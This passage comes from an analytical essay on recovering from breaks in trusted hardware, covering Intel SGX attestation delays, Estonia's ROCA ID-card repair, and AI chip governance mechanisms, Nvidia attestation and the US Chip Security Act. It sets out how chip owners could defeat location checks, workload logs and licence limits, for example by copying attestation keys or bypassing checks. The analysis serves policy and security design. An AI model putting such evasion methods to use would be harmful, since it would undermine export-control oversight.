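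SGX.Fail therefore expected PowerDVD to go on accepting outdated machines. To limit the damage, it suggested that CyberLink divide its users into small groups with different disc keys. CyberLink could then trace a pirated copy to one group's key and revoke that key. Films released afterwards would no longer play with it, but the leaked key would still open older discs.

### From six weeks to twelve months

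Intel first planned to begin rejecting machines with the August 2022 flaws by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their results, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some processors and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Intel had received a private warning about ÆPIC Leak in December 2021, almost a year before the earlier of these dates.

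Intel had planned to enforce another set of fixes from 19 July 2022, but it postponed this too, aiming to enforce them by 18 April 2023. It cited feedback from its partners and malfunctions on some of the affected products.

Intel's main argument for waiting is still that immediate rejection would cut off many users, and the software company often doesn't control their machines. Intel explains that under EPID, its own service checked every report and applied the same policy to everyone. Software companies disagreed about how long the grace period should be, and some wanted none, so Intel chose a delay that satisfied most of them.

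Intel's newer system, designed for datacentres, lets each verifier choose its own delay. The verifier can keep using its saved copy of Intel's list until the copy expires, usually after 30 days. For a longer or more precise grace period, it can read the date of the machine's patch level from the result and apply its own rule, which may differ between programs.

The early edition of a new list comes out on the day of disclosure. The standard edition, which is the default, originally followed six to eight weeks later, but the gap has grown to 12 months. Intel's older calendar gives the dates for recovery 18, and Intel's later one covers the next three:

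| Recovery | Early edition | Standard edition |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Under this calendar, a verifier with the default setting still doesn't require the February 2026 fixes in December 2026. The overlap between recoveries can make the default further out of date. From 10 February to 13 May 2026, the standard edition enforced only recovery 18, while the early edition had reached recovery 21.

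A grace period is reasonable because patches can malfunction and cloud companies need time to test them on large fleets. The requirements can also be wrong. In May 2025, Intel's early edition mistakenly required a BIOS update, and Scott_R_Intel scheduled the correction for 8 August, nearly three months later. Verifiers that used the standard edition avoided the problem.

But 12 months is hard to justify as a default for anyone with valuable secrets. It is about seven times the median delay that van Schaik and colleagues found for BIOS updates, and nearly three times the delay for the slowest manufacturer. A bank could use the early edition and give its cloud provider, say, 60 days to comply. The default mostly affects verifiers that have never considered how long to allow, which are probably also the least likely to notice that a machine is missing last year's fixes.

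### An old list with a valid signature

The long overlap created another problem, because a machine's operator can supply the list as well as the report. Beekman (2025) explained in *Act now* that Intel had signed several versions of the list that were valid at the same time. A cloud provider that had not installed the latest fixes could give its customer the older version, under which its servers still counted as up to date.

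The list's expiry date doesn't prevent this, because Intel keeps issuing the standard edition with new dates until the 12 months end. Each version has a number that rises with every recovery, but a customer who relied only on Intel's signatures had no signed record of the latest number to compare it with.

The risk was small when editions of the list were at most six weeks apart. But Intel kept an outdated list valid for up to six months after its March 2024 recovery, and for 12 months after the one in November. A provider could then put off security updates for a year, and a customer relying on the outdated list couldn't tell. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. Fortanix sells confidential computing products and had an interest in publicising the problem.

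In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of recent recovery numbers. A verifier can now reject any patch list whose number is too low, provided its software checks the number against Intel's list. Beekman therefore told customers who use an outside verification service to ask whether the service had added this check. Scott_R_Intel describes the recovery numbers mainly as a convenience for customers whose servers are between the early and standard editions, and this description may have led some readers to miss the numbers' importance for security.

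### Flaws disclosed since February 2026

Recovery 21 in February 2026 covered only TDX, and more TDX flaws followed on 11 August. Intel (2026) announced a medium-severity flaw in some Xeon 6 server processors and released microcode to fix it the same day. Intel also plans a TCB recovery but gave no date in the notice. Owners could install the fix immediately, but customers can't require proof that it is installed until Intel publishes the new patch level.

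A separate August notice from Intel (2026) lists three flaws in TDX's software module, one of them rated high severity. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers, they affect version 1.5.28 and earlier. The February recovery required version 1.5.24, so a provider that installed exactly that version would have these flaws. The default service won't enforce even the February requirement until 2027.

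Intel's recoveries also stop for old processors. Intel says that it stops checking a product for new flaws after support ends, and that from the next recovery onwards its list gives that product no positive result. This rule is sensible, but an owner whose processor has reached this point can't regain a good status by installing anything.

### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017, Estonia had to repair a flaw in its national identity cards that became known as ROCA. Estonians use the cards to log in to online services and make legally binding signatures. Because of the way the cards' Infineon chips generated RSA keys, someone with enough computing power could have calculated a card's private key from its public key.

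About 800,000 cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), a statement from the country's Information System Authority, describes the first 100 days of the response:

| Date | Days since the warning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | 0 | Researchers warn the authority |
| 5 September | 6 | The authority tells the public |
| 25 October | 56 | An update for the cards is ready |
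| 3 November | 65 | Police suspend 760,000 cards' certificates |
| 6 November | 68 | Owners have renewed 120,000 cards |
| 8 December | 100 | Owners have renewed about 330,000 cards |
| 1 April 2018 | 214 | Authorities revoke the certificates of almost 300,000 unrenewed cards |

RIA disclosed the possible vulnerability in Estonian ID cards before it had a fix. In *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), it called the risk theoretical and said the cards still worked. The police suspended the certificates only when an update was available and the danger of an attack had grown.

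The update moved the cards to elliptic-curve keys, which they could use without the faulty RSA code, rather than correcting that code. According to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, a case study by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, the engineers chose this approach quickly because they had few alternatives. Most of the time went into writing and testing the new software and preparing online services to accept the new keys.

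Owners could renew a card from their own computer or at a police service point. RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* reported that about 92,000 of the first 120,000 renewals were remote. ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reported that another 18,000 people had to go in person because their cards dated from before the remote system existed.

The update system had technical problems when the main effort began on 31 October. From 3 to 5 November, only the roughly 35,000 people who needed the cards for their work could renew them, and the health minister warned of disruption in hospitals. The police later extended their opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres.

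By the end of March 2018, owners had renewed 494,000 cards. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) puts this at 95% of the cards that people used online. Most of the unrenewed cards had not been used online for a year, but about 30,000 had. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

Estonia stopped accepting unrepaired cards 65 days after the first private warning and carried out the final revocation on day 214. Intel took longer to reach its first recovery date for ÆPIC Leak, which came 359 days after the private warning.

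Estonia had some advantages over Intel. Intel has to coordinate with many computer makers and doesn't know who owns each processor, whereas the Estonian police had issued the cards, knew who held them and could suspend every certificate at once. The flaw was also easier to work around, since the chips already supported another type of key and an attacker who calculated an old RSA key would not learn the new one.

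Estonian card owners also had a strong reason to cooperate. A suspended card couldn't be used for about 1,500 state services and 5,000 private ones, though mobile-ID, a phone-based alternative, still worked. PowerDVD's customers had much less reason to update, because the program kept working on an outdated PC.

### Secrets from before the repair

Estonia's new card keys, like Intel's new sealing keys, didn't protect data encrypted under the old ones. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) notes that the flaw could have allowed an attacker to decrypt documents as well as sign them. A person who in 2017 saved a document encrypted for an old card could still calculate that card's private key today and read the document.

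Old signatures were easier to protect than old encrypted files. Estonia's legally binding signatures carry a time stamp, so a court can tell whether someone signed a contract before the flaw became known. An attacker who later obtains the private key can make new signatures but can't give them an old time stamp, unless the time-stamping service has also failed. There is no similar way to keep an old file secret.

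Developers can reduce the loss only by preparing before a break. The Secret Network used one seed for about 25 months, so extracting it once exposed data from all 25 months. If the network had changed the seed every month, given new nodes only the latest one and deleted the rest, an attacker who joined late would have got only the current balances and up to a month of transactions. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend using separate keys instead of one master key, and planning how to erase data from machines that were trustworthy when they received it. They also advise cutting off affected machines until a fix is available. SGX.Fail suggests that the Secret Network could do this automatically as soon as a flaw becomes public.

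These precautions limit how much an attacker can get, but they don't shorten how long old secrets matter. A film key loses most of its value within a few years, while a record of someone's finances may remain sensitive for decades. Recovery protects only secrets the attacker has not yet reached, which in practice are mostly those created after the repair.

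## What AI chip governance mechanisms can recover after a break

Most card holders in Estonia wanted their cards to work as the issuer intended, but the owner of an AI chip may want a broken mechanism to stay broken if it reports on them or limits what they can do.

The US government restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China, but it can't easily track a chip after it is sold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

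Most proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms would have a chip do one of four things: prove roughly where it is, report what it has been computing, stop working unless someone renews its licence, or block fast connections to chips outside an approved group.

### Location verification

In the usual proposal for verifying a chip's location, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. As in the timed erasure protocols, the speed of light limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

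Real networks are slower than light, which makes the estimate rough. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. The estimate also doesn't identify the chip's user, who could be renting it from another country.

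Suppose a company in Singapore buys some GPUs and secretly sends them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, so the GPUs would fail a check that requires them to answer a server in Singapore within two milliseconds. But if the company has copied the GPUs' attestation keys, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign the replies in time while the GPUs work in Shenzhen.

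A firmware bug that doesn't expose the key is much less useful to this owner. The owner may be able to use it to make the GPU sign anything, but the random number still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. Location verification therefore still works after some breaks that would defeat the other mechanisms.

If the owner got the old attestation key through a firmware bug, an update that brings a new key can repair attestation. If the root secret leaked, the chip needs to be inspected and re-enrolled. An owner who refuses these repairs loses the verifier's trust and may have to explain where the GPUs are, but the GPUs in Shenzhen keep running at full speed.

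### Reports of what a chip has computed

A regulator might want to check that a company has declared every large training run. Each chip could keep a signed log of the programs it ran and how much computation they used, and the regulator could compare the logs with the company's declarations.

The chip's firmware would probably measure the workload, so an owner who subverts the firmware can leave a training run out of the log. The chip then signs the false log with its genuine key. No physical limit exposes a false log the way the speed of light can expose a false location. An owner with a copied key doesn't need the chip and can use a laptop to sign logs that falsely report GPUs as idle.

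The repair is again new firmware with a new key, but it restores trust only in logs made after the update. A regulator who learns in June that a flaw has existed since January has five months of logs that may be false, and no update can correct them. The regulator would need other evidence for that period, such as the data centre's electricity use.

An owner who refuses the update can't produce logs that the regulator accepts. This gives the owner a reason to update only if the rules treat a missing log as a violation. If they treat it as a technical fault, the owner can keep refusing the update and blame the missing logs on faults.

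### Licences that the owner has to renew

Under a licensing scheme, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and the expiry date. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops.

An owner could get around this in several ways:

- **Stealing the licensor's signing key** lets the owner write licences for any chip. An update can install a different public key on chips that still accept updates.
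- **Turning back the clock** keeps an old licence valid. A licence that covers a fixed amount of computation avoids this, provided the owner can't reset the counter either.
- **Copying the chip's attestation key** lets the owner tell the licensor that the chip has the latest firmware when it doesn't, and so obtain a licence for a vulnerable chip.
- **Bypassing the check** makes the chip run without any licence.

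The licensor can respond to a firmware flaw by renewing licences only for chips that have installed the fix. This puts pressure on owners whose chips still check their licences, because those chips will stop working if they aren't updated. It has no effect on owners who have already bypassed the check, because their chips will keep running without a new licence.

### Limits on connecting chips

Companies train the largest models on thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. A chip could allow fast connections only to an approved group of other chips, so that a buyer could use a few chips together but couldn't combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. Each chip would check the identity of the chip at the other end of the link.

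Breaking one chip achieves little here, because the unmodified chips around it would still refuse the connection. To make the connection, the owner has to modify the chips at both ends or give the modified chip a copied identity that its neighbours accept.

The work needed to modify a whole cluster depends on the kind of break. The voltage attack on AMD's Milan took up to four hours of preparation per system. If an attack on an AI chip took four hours of skilled work per chip, 10,000 chips would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working for a year. That would deter a small company but probably not a government. If the attack used only software, a script could modify the whole cluster in a day.

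The manufacturer could extend a repair to part of such a cluster by designing new firmware to block fast links to any chip that can't prove it has the fix. An owner who keeps the old firmware on every chip avoids this restriction but then can't add newly bought, patched chips to the cluster, which matters if the cluster has to grow.

The manufacturer could also leave the fast links between chips out of the silicon. Such a chip has no check to bypass or key to steal, so breaking the root of trust doesn't remove the limit. But the limit permanently applies to every buyer of that model, including those with a legitimate use for a large cluster.

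### Why reports can recover and limits often can't

Location checks and workload logs are reporting mechanisms. After a break, the regulator can stop accepting reports from a particular key or firmware version. This takes effect outside the chip and doesn't require the owner's cooperation.

The regulator recovers only part of what it had. It knows which reports to ignore, but it doesn't know where the chip is or what the chip is doing. To find out, it needs a report from the chip after repair or an inspection. Meanwhile, it is no longer relying on false information and can treat the owner accordingly.

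Licences and connection limits are limiting mechanisms, which the chip itself has to enforce. Once an owner has bypassed the check, anything the manufacturer sends takes effect only through code that the owner controls. The owner's firmware can ignore a licence's expiry, reject an update and never download a revocation list. The regulator can declare the chip untrustworthy, but this doesn't restore the limit.

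PowerDVD's maker could at least have withheld the keys for new discs from a user who had broken SGX. Withholding a licence would not stop an AI chip whose licence check has been disabled, because the chip already contains everything it needs to multiply matrices.

Some mechanisms combine reporting with a limit. For example, a licensor may require a location report before each license renewal. If the owner forges the report, the licensor can recover by revoking the key and refusing the next renewal, because the limit still works. But better location reports won't restore a limit that the owner has removed.

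### Compliance firmware with an expiry date

One way to keep a limit working is to put it in firmware that expires. The chip would run each release for, say, 90 days, after which the owner would have to install a newer one. Vulnerable versions would go out of use without anyone persuading owners to update.

Suppose a serious flaw becomes public on day 0 and the manufacturer releases a fix on day 30. An owner who installed the old version on day 29 can run it until day 119. If they work out how to exploit the flaw before then, they can remove the expiry check along with the other limits. Otherwise, they must install the fix or stop using the chip.

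An attack therefore has to succeed before the expiry date, and most owners probably wouldn't manage one in time, because few companies would try to break their own chips and many flaws are hard to exploit. A shorter period before expiry gives attackers less time but makes more work for everyone else.

The deadline offers limited protection because expired firmware still contains the flaw. An owner could store a few chips with the old version and return to them a year later with a working exploit. The deadline would hold only if the firmware checked its expiry date before running any code the owner might exploit, and if the owner couldn't falsify the date. A fuse counter doesn't protect stored chips that have never run the newer version.

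A boot ROM bug defeats the scheme completely, because the owner can use it to start modified firmware that never expires, and no later release can prevent this. A leaked firmware signing key has the same effect unless the chip has already switched to another key.

Expiring firmware also creates a new risk for honest owners. If the manufacturer's update service failed for long enough, or the manufacturer stopped supporting a model, working chips would shut down. Whoever controlled the updates could also shut down a customer's chips on purpose, so foreign buyers would reasonably regard the scheme as a remote kill switch.

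Expiry seems useful for getting fixes onto chips that nobody has broken yet, but it can't restore control over a chip whose owner has already removed the expiry check.

### How Nvidia's data-centre GPUs attest

Nvidia's GPUs are the main subject of the US proposals, and they already have some of the parts a reporting mechanism needs. Nvidia's account of their security features starts with the V100, which authenticated its start-up firmware. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, the type of attack that broke AMD's Milan. Hopper, the H100's generation, added a root of trust on the chip and signed reports of what the chip had started.

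Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also has a private signing key in its fuses, and Nvidia says the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host computer. If so, a firmware bug shouldn't leak it directly, although the bug might still expose a key derived from it.

Attestation uses the usual random number, signed report and chain of certificates. The server sends the report to Nvidia's attestation service or to a verifier the customer runs. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results a verifier receives, the verifier also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads signed reference measurements for the installed versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's equivalent of a PC's BIOS) and compares them with the report.

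The results also show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are off. They can include the GPU's physical connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another. A regulator could use these connection records to check how an owner had linked the chips, which would be a version of the connection limit based on reporting.

Nothing in the list covers where the GPU is or what program it is running. Nvidia's attestation establishes that a genuine GPU has approved firmware, and a governance scheme would have to build reports of the GPU's location and program on top of that.

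Nvidia has started to do this for location with Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors a customer's GPUs. A program on each server collects data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, and the attestation check runs daily or on demand. Nvidia says the program is read-only, meaning it can't change the server's settings, and has published its source code. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia says the service has no kill switch.

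Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For a Hopper GPU such as the H100, the verifier seems to depend on unattested data from a program on the owner's server. A hostile owner could alter that program without breaking any root of trust. Even on the newer GPUs, Nvidia describes only the firmware measurements as signed by the chip, so a hostile owner may be able to falsify the rest of the data in the same way.

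### How Nvidia updates firmware and revokes certificates

Some of a GPU's firmware arrives with its driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the driver gives the GPU's security processor the location of a firmware image, along with a hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The security processor checks and starts the image, which then loads the GPU's main firmware. A driver update can therefore repair this firmware, but the owner's operating system controls which signed version is offered.

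Customers install VBIOS and server firmware updates separately. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that for Hopper servers running firmware 1.8.0 or later in its secure mode, Nvidia doesn't support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. That may mean that the hardware blocks the older versions, or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs them.

Nvidia can revoke the certificate for an individual GPU or for a particular driver or VBIOS version. Nvidia's *Releases* dates this service to July 2023 for the H100 and August 2024 for NVSwitches.

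The verifier checks one certificate at a time instead of downloading a complete revocation list, and receives the status "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, while Intel's lists usually last 30 days. A verifier can include a random number in its request so that nobody can replay an older response, but Nvidia's sample request doesn't include one.

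Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked driver or VBIOS version is no longer usable and tells the customer to switch to another. "Usable" seems to mean usable for attestation, since a GPU can run ordinary calculations without contacting the online service that provides the revocation status. Revocation can therefore repair a mechanism that reports on a GPU, but it doesn't enforce a limit on what the GPU can run.

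Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can reverse. The verifier then receives a warning. This would be useful while Nvidia investigates a suspected leak, because Nvidia could restore a customer's certificate if the suspicion proved wrong.

A GPU can fail attestation without having been tampered with. On certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's repair process permanently turns off faulty memory channels by burning fuses. This changes the GPU's measurements, and with some driver versions a repaired GPU could fail attestation. Nvidia says such failures aren't a security vulnerability. A regulator who treated every failure as evidence of smuggling would wrongly accuse customers whose GPUs had only been repaired.

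Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for customers who don't want their servers to contact Nvidia. It stores the reference measurements and revocation data on site and can serve networks with no internet connection. This suits a bank checking its own GPUs, but export controls require a verifier outside the owner's control. An isolated site also receives new revocations only when someone brings in the data.

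### What Nvidia has not made public

Several facts that decide whether a GPU could recover from a serious break don't appear to be public:

- Nvidia doesn't explain which firmware changes give the GPU a new attestation key. The verifier checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, which suggests an arrangement like DICE, but this doesn't show how much of the firmware the key depends on.
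- It doesn't say how the GPU blocks old firmware, or how many times it can raise the minimum version.
- There is no public account of whether Nvidia can patch the boot ROM, or whether the GPU has spare fuses for a new identity key or firmware signing key.
- Nvidia publishes nothing like Intel's dated list of patch levels, so outsiders can't tell how long it normally waits before revoking a vulnerable version.
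- It doesn't describe how Fleet Intelligence determines a GPU's location, or how the service would respond to a copied key.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description could help attackers. But regulators would need these answers before relying on the chips, and they could ask Nvidia for them in confidence. Without them, nobody outside Nvidia can say whether recovering from a leaked identity key would require a firmware update or a new GPU.

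### Pressure outside the chip

If a chip can't enforce a repair, others can still impose consequences on owners who refuse it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence service, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the GPUs are still there.

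Voltgrid News points out that the announcement has no start date, list of covered models or penalty for refusing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, so refusing may disqualify them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that new US rules on remote access to GPU servers cover Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide.

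Each type of pressure takes something different from an owner who refuses a repair:

| Pressure | What the owner loses | Why it is weaker against smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware support | Bug fixes and support for newer software | The existing driver keeps working, and copies of new ones are easy to get |
| Cloud access | Partner status, and customers who demand attestation | The holder may use the chips privately |
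| Repair | Replacements for chips that fail | The holder can keep spares or pay an independent workshop |
| Further sales | The next generation of chips | Another company can place the next order |
| Inspection | The ability to hide missing chips | Inspectors don't know where the chips are, or can't enter the country |

A large cloud company in Malaysia that wants new GPUs every year would probably install a patch if refusing could cut off its supply. That threat would probably have less effect on a smuggler, who has already given up warranty repairs and official support, or on the final user, who may never have dealt with Nvidia.

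Pressure works better on the original buyer, before the chips disappear. If a buyer's GPUs attest every day and 500 of them suddenly stop, Nvidia can ask for an explanation within days, halt further deliveries and send an inspector. Any smuggled chips will still work, but the buyer can't easily divert more.

A leaked attestation key removes this warning, because a computer at the original site can keep responding in place of the missing GPUs. Inspectors who count the chips and read their serial numbers would still notice that the GPUs are gone. Physical inspection is slow and expensive, but it doesn't depend on the chip's root of trust, so it can still be used after any of the five kinds of break.

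### The US Chip Security Act

The main attempt to put such checks into US law is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. The bill reportedly excludes kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It therefore concerns reporting mechanisms, which are more likely to recover from a break.

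The mechanism doesn't have to be inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, under which software, firmware, hardware or physical measures all qualify. Commerce could choose location signals, periodic inspections on site, or statements by the companies themselves. (News reports call these statements "attestations", but they are a company's word and not a chip's signed report.)

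This flexibility would help if someone extracted the keys of a whole GPU model, because Commerce could require inspections for that model until the manufacturer had a repair. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment beforehand. The objection seems right, and it matters more if inspections have to replace a broken electronic check.

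The bill also anticipates tampering. It would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This is a sensible rule because a missing confirmation counts as a problem even without proof of smuggling. However, a convincing forged confirmation wouldn't trigger a report.

Rehman compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill:

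| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days after the law takes effect | 1 year |
| Require reports of diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with the later deadlines, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. The requirements apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so they would have little effect on GPUs that foreign owners already have and keep.

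Commerce could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but wouldn't have to. Rehman thinks this record should be compulsory. The possibility of a break strengthens the case, because a regulator who has just revoked a GPU model's attestation needs to know which users to visit.

Congress is considering the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to include it along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (compared in Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions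 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures, and that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. The final text was not yet available as of 4 December, so its deadlines and definitions may differ from the committee's version. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also backs the three measures and wants a tag on every exported chip showing its destination country.

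In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. In its November announcement, Nvidia said it looked forward to working with Congress against smuggling but didn't endorse this bill by name.

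Foster and the industry association may mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia can clearly build a GPU that signs a reply to a location server, and inspections need no new technology. It is harder to determine whether those replies would stay reliable if an owner had months alone with the hardware, and an assurance that Nvidia can implement the requirement doesn't establish that they would.

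## Whether one break permanently frees existing AI chips

Once an owner has removed a limit from an AI chip, that chip usually stays free for as long as it works. Whether the same break frees other chips of that model depends mainly on how much work each one takes. Software that anyone can copy can free every such chip whose owner wants to use it, while an attack that requires altering each chip in a laboratory may free only a few.

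### The case for yes

Suppose every chip of a popular model checks its licence with the same code, and someone publishes a way around the check. Every other owner can then use the same method, because their chips have the same flaw. A flaw in the boot ROM normally can't be patched, and if the flaw is in firmware, an owner who wants an unrestricted chip won't install the patch.

The flaw may be deliberate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 proposed mechanisms and considers supply-chain sabotage the most serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run.

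Supporters of these mechanisms accept much of this argument. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a think-tank report that favours building them, concedes that manufacturers don't typically design today's versions to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that a physical attack on a single weak point could defeat a limit in firmware.

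An owner may be able to get around licensing without breaking a chip's security. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a proposal for licences in firmware, points out that a single licence could serve thousands of chips if they have no unique ID, or one that is easy to change.

### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s, the US government tried to introduce a mechanism fixed in silicon, the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency developed the chip, which encrypted phone calls but let government agencies recover the key to a conversation. Each conversation carried a data field that made this recovery possible, and the receiving chip decrypted the conversation only if the field passed a 16-bit check.

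In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported that a 16-bit check was too short. A random field passes such a check once in 65,536 tries on average, so a user could keep trying until one passed. The chips would then encrypt and decrypt as usual, but the agencies would find no usable key in the field. Trying random fields was too slow for setting up a phone call but practical for email.

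The user didn't have to open the Clipper chip or steal a key, and no update could lengthen the check in chips already made. But according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of research on governing AI chips, worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept the chip from being widely adopted. The government therefore never had to deal with millions of flawed chips in use, but a regulator of AI chips might.

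### The case for no

The main reply is that many attacks work on only one chip at a time. A state laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire its circuits, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for a state.

Petrie proposes a chip that would make such attacks as laborious as possible. It has thousands of small security blocks scattered among the circuits that do the calculations. Each block works independently:

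1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance. Each operation then lowers it by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its own small part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or passing on data.

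An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the calculations they take part in. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for protection against voltage disturbances and against secrets leaking through power use. Protection against leaks matters less in Petrie's main design, because its blocks hold no secrets.

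Thousands of blocks are little help if they all share the same flaw. A flaw in the signature check, like EntrySign, would open every block on every chip. Theft of the licensor's private key would do the same, and no update could replace the matching public key because it is part of the circuitry. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different block designs on each chip, using separate keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to cooperate in signing a licence.

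*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also recommends varying the design between chips, so that a successful attack works on only some of them. Suppose any one design has a 20% chance of a serious break in a given year. If all chips share one design, the chance of losing control of all of them is also 20%. With five equally common designs that fail independently, that chance falls to about 1 in 3,000, but the chance of losing at least one design rises to 67%. Variety therefore makes a complete loss much less likely, but the expected loss is still 20% of the chips. Determined buyers can also seek out chips with the broken design, as people did with old Switch consoles.

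A flaw frees a chip only if the owner uses it, and most owners probably wouldn't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies are easy to inspect and have a lot to lose by breaking export rules.

CNAS proposes a hardened security module that stops the chip from working without current firmware and, where required, a current licence. Owners would keep depending on the supplier and would have to install its fixes. Like firmware that expires, this can't restore control over a chip whose owner has already broken the module.

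### The vulnerable share of computing power

Owners also replace their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that this limits the damage, because attackers have to start again if the next generation fixes the flaw. A simple model shows roughly how much replacement helps.

Suppose the world's installed AI computing power doubles every T months, and chips without the flaw start shipping L months after the break. Every chip sold before month L has the flaw, and no chip sold later does. If nobody retires any chips, the vulnerable share at month t, for t of at least L, is

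vulnerable share = 2^(−(t−L)/T)

With T and L both equal to 12, and 100 units of computing power at the time of the break, the stock develops like this:

| Months after the break | Vulnerable | Fixed | Total | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 12 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 24 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| 36 | 200 | 600 | 800 | 25% |

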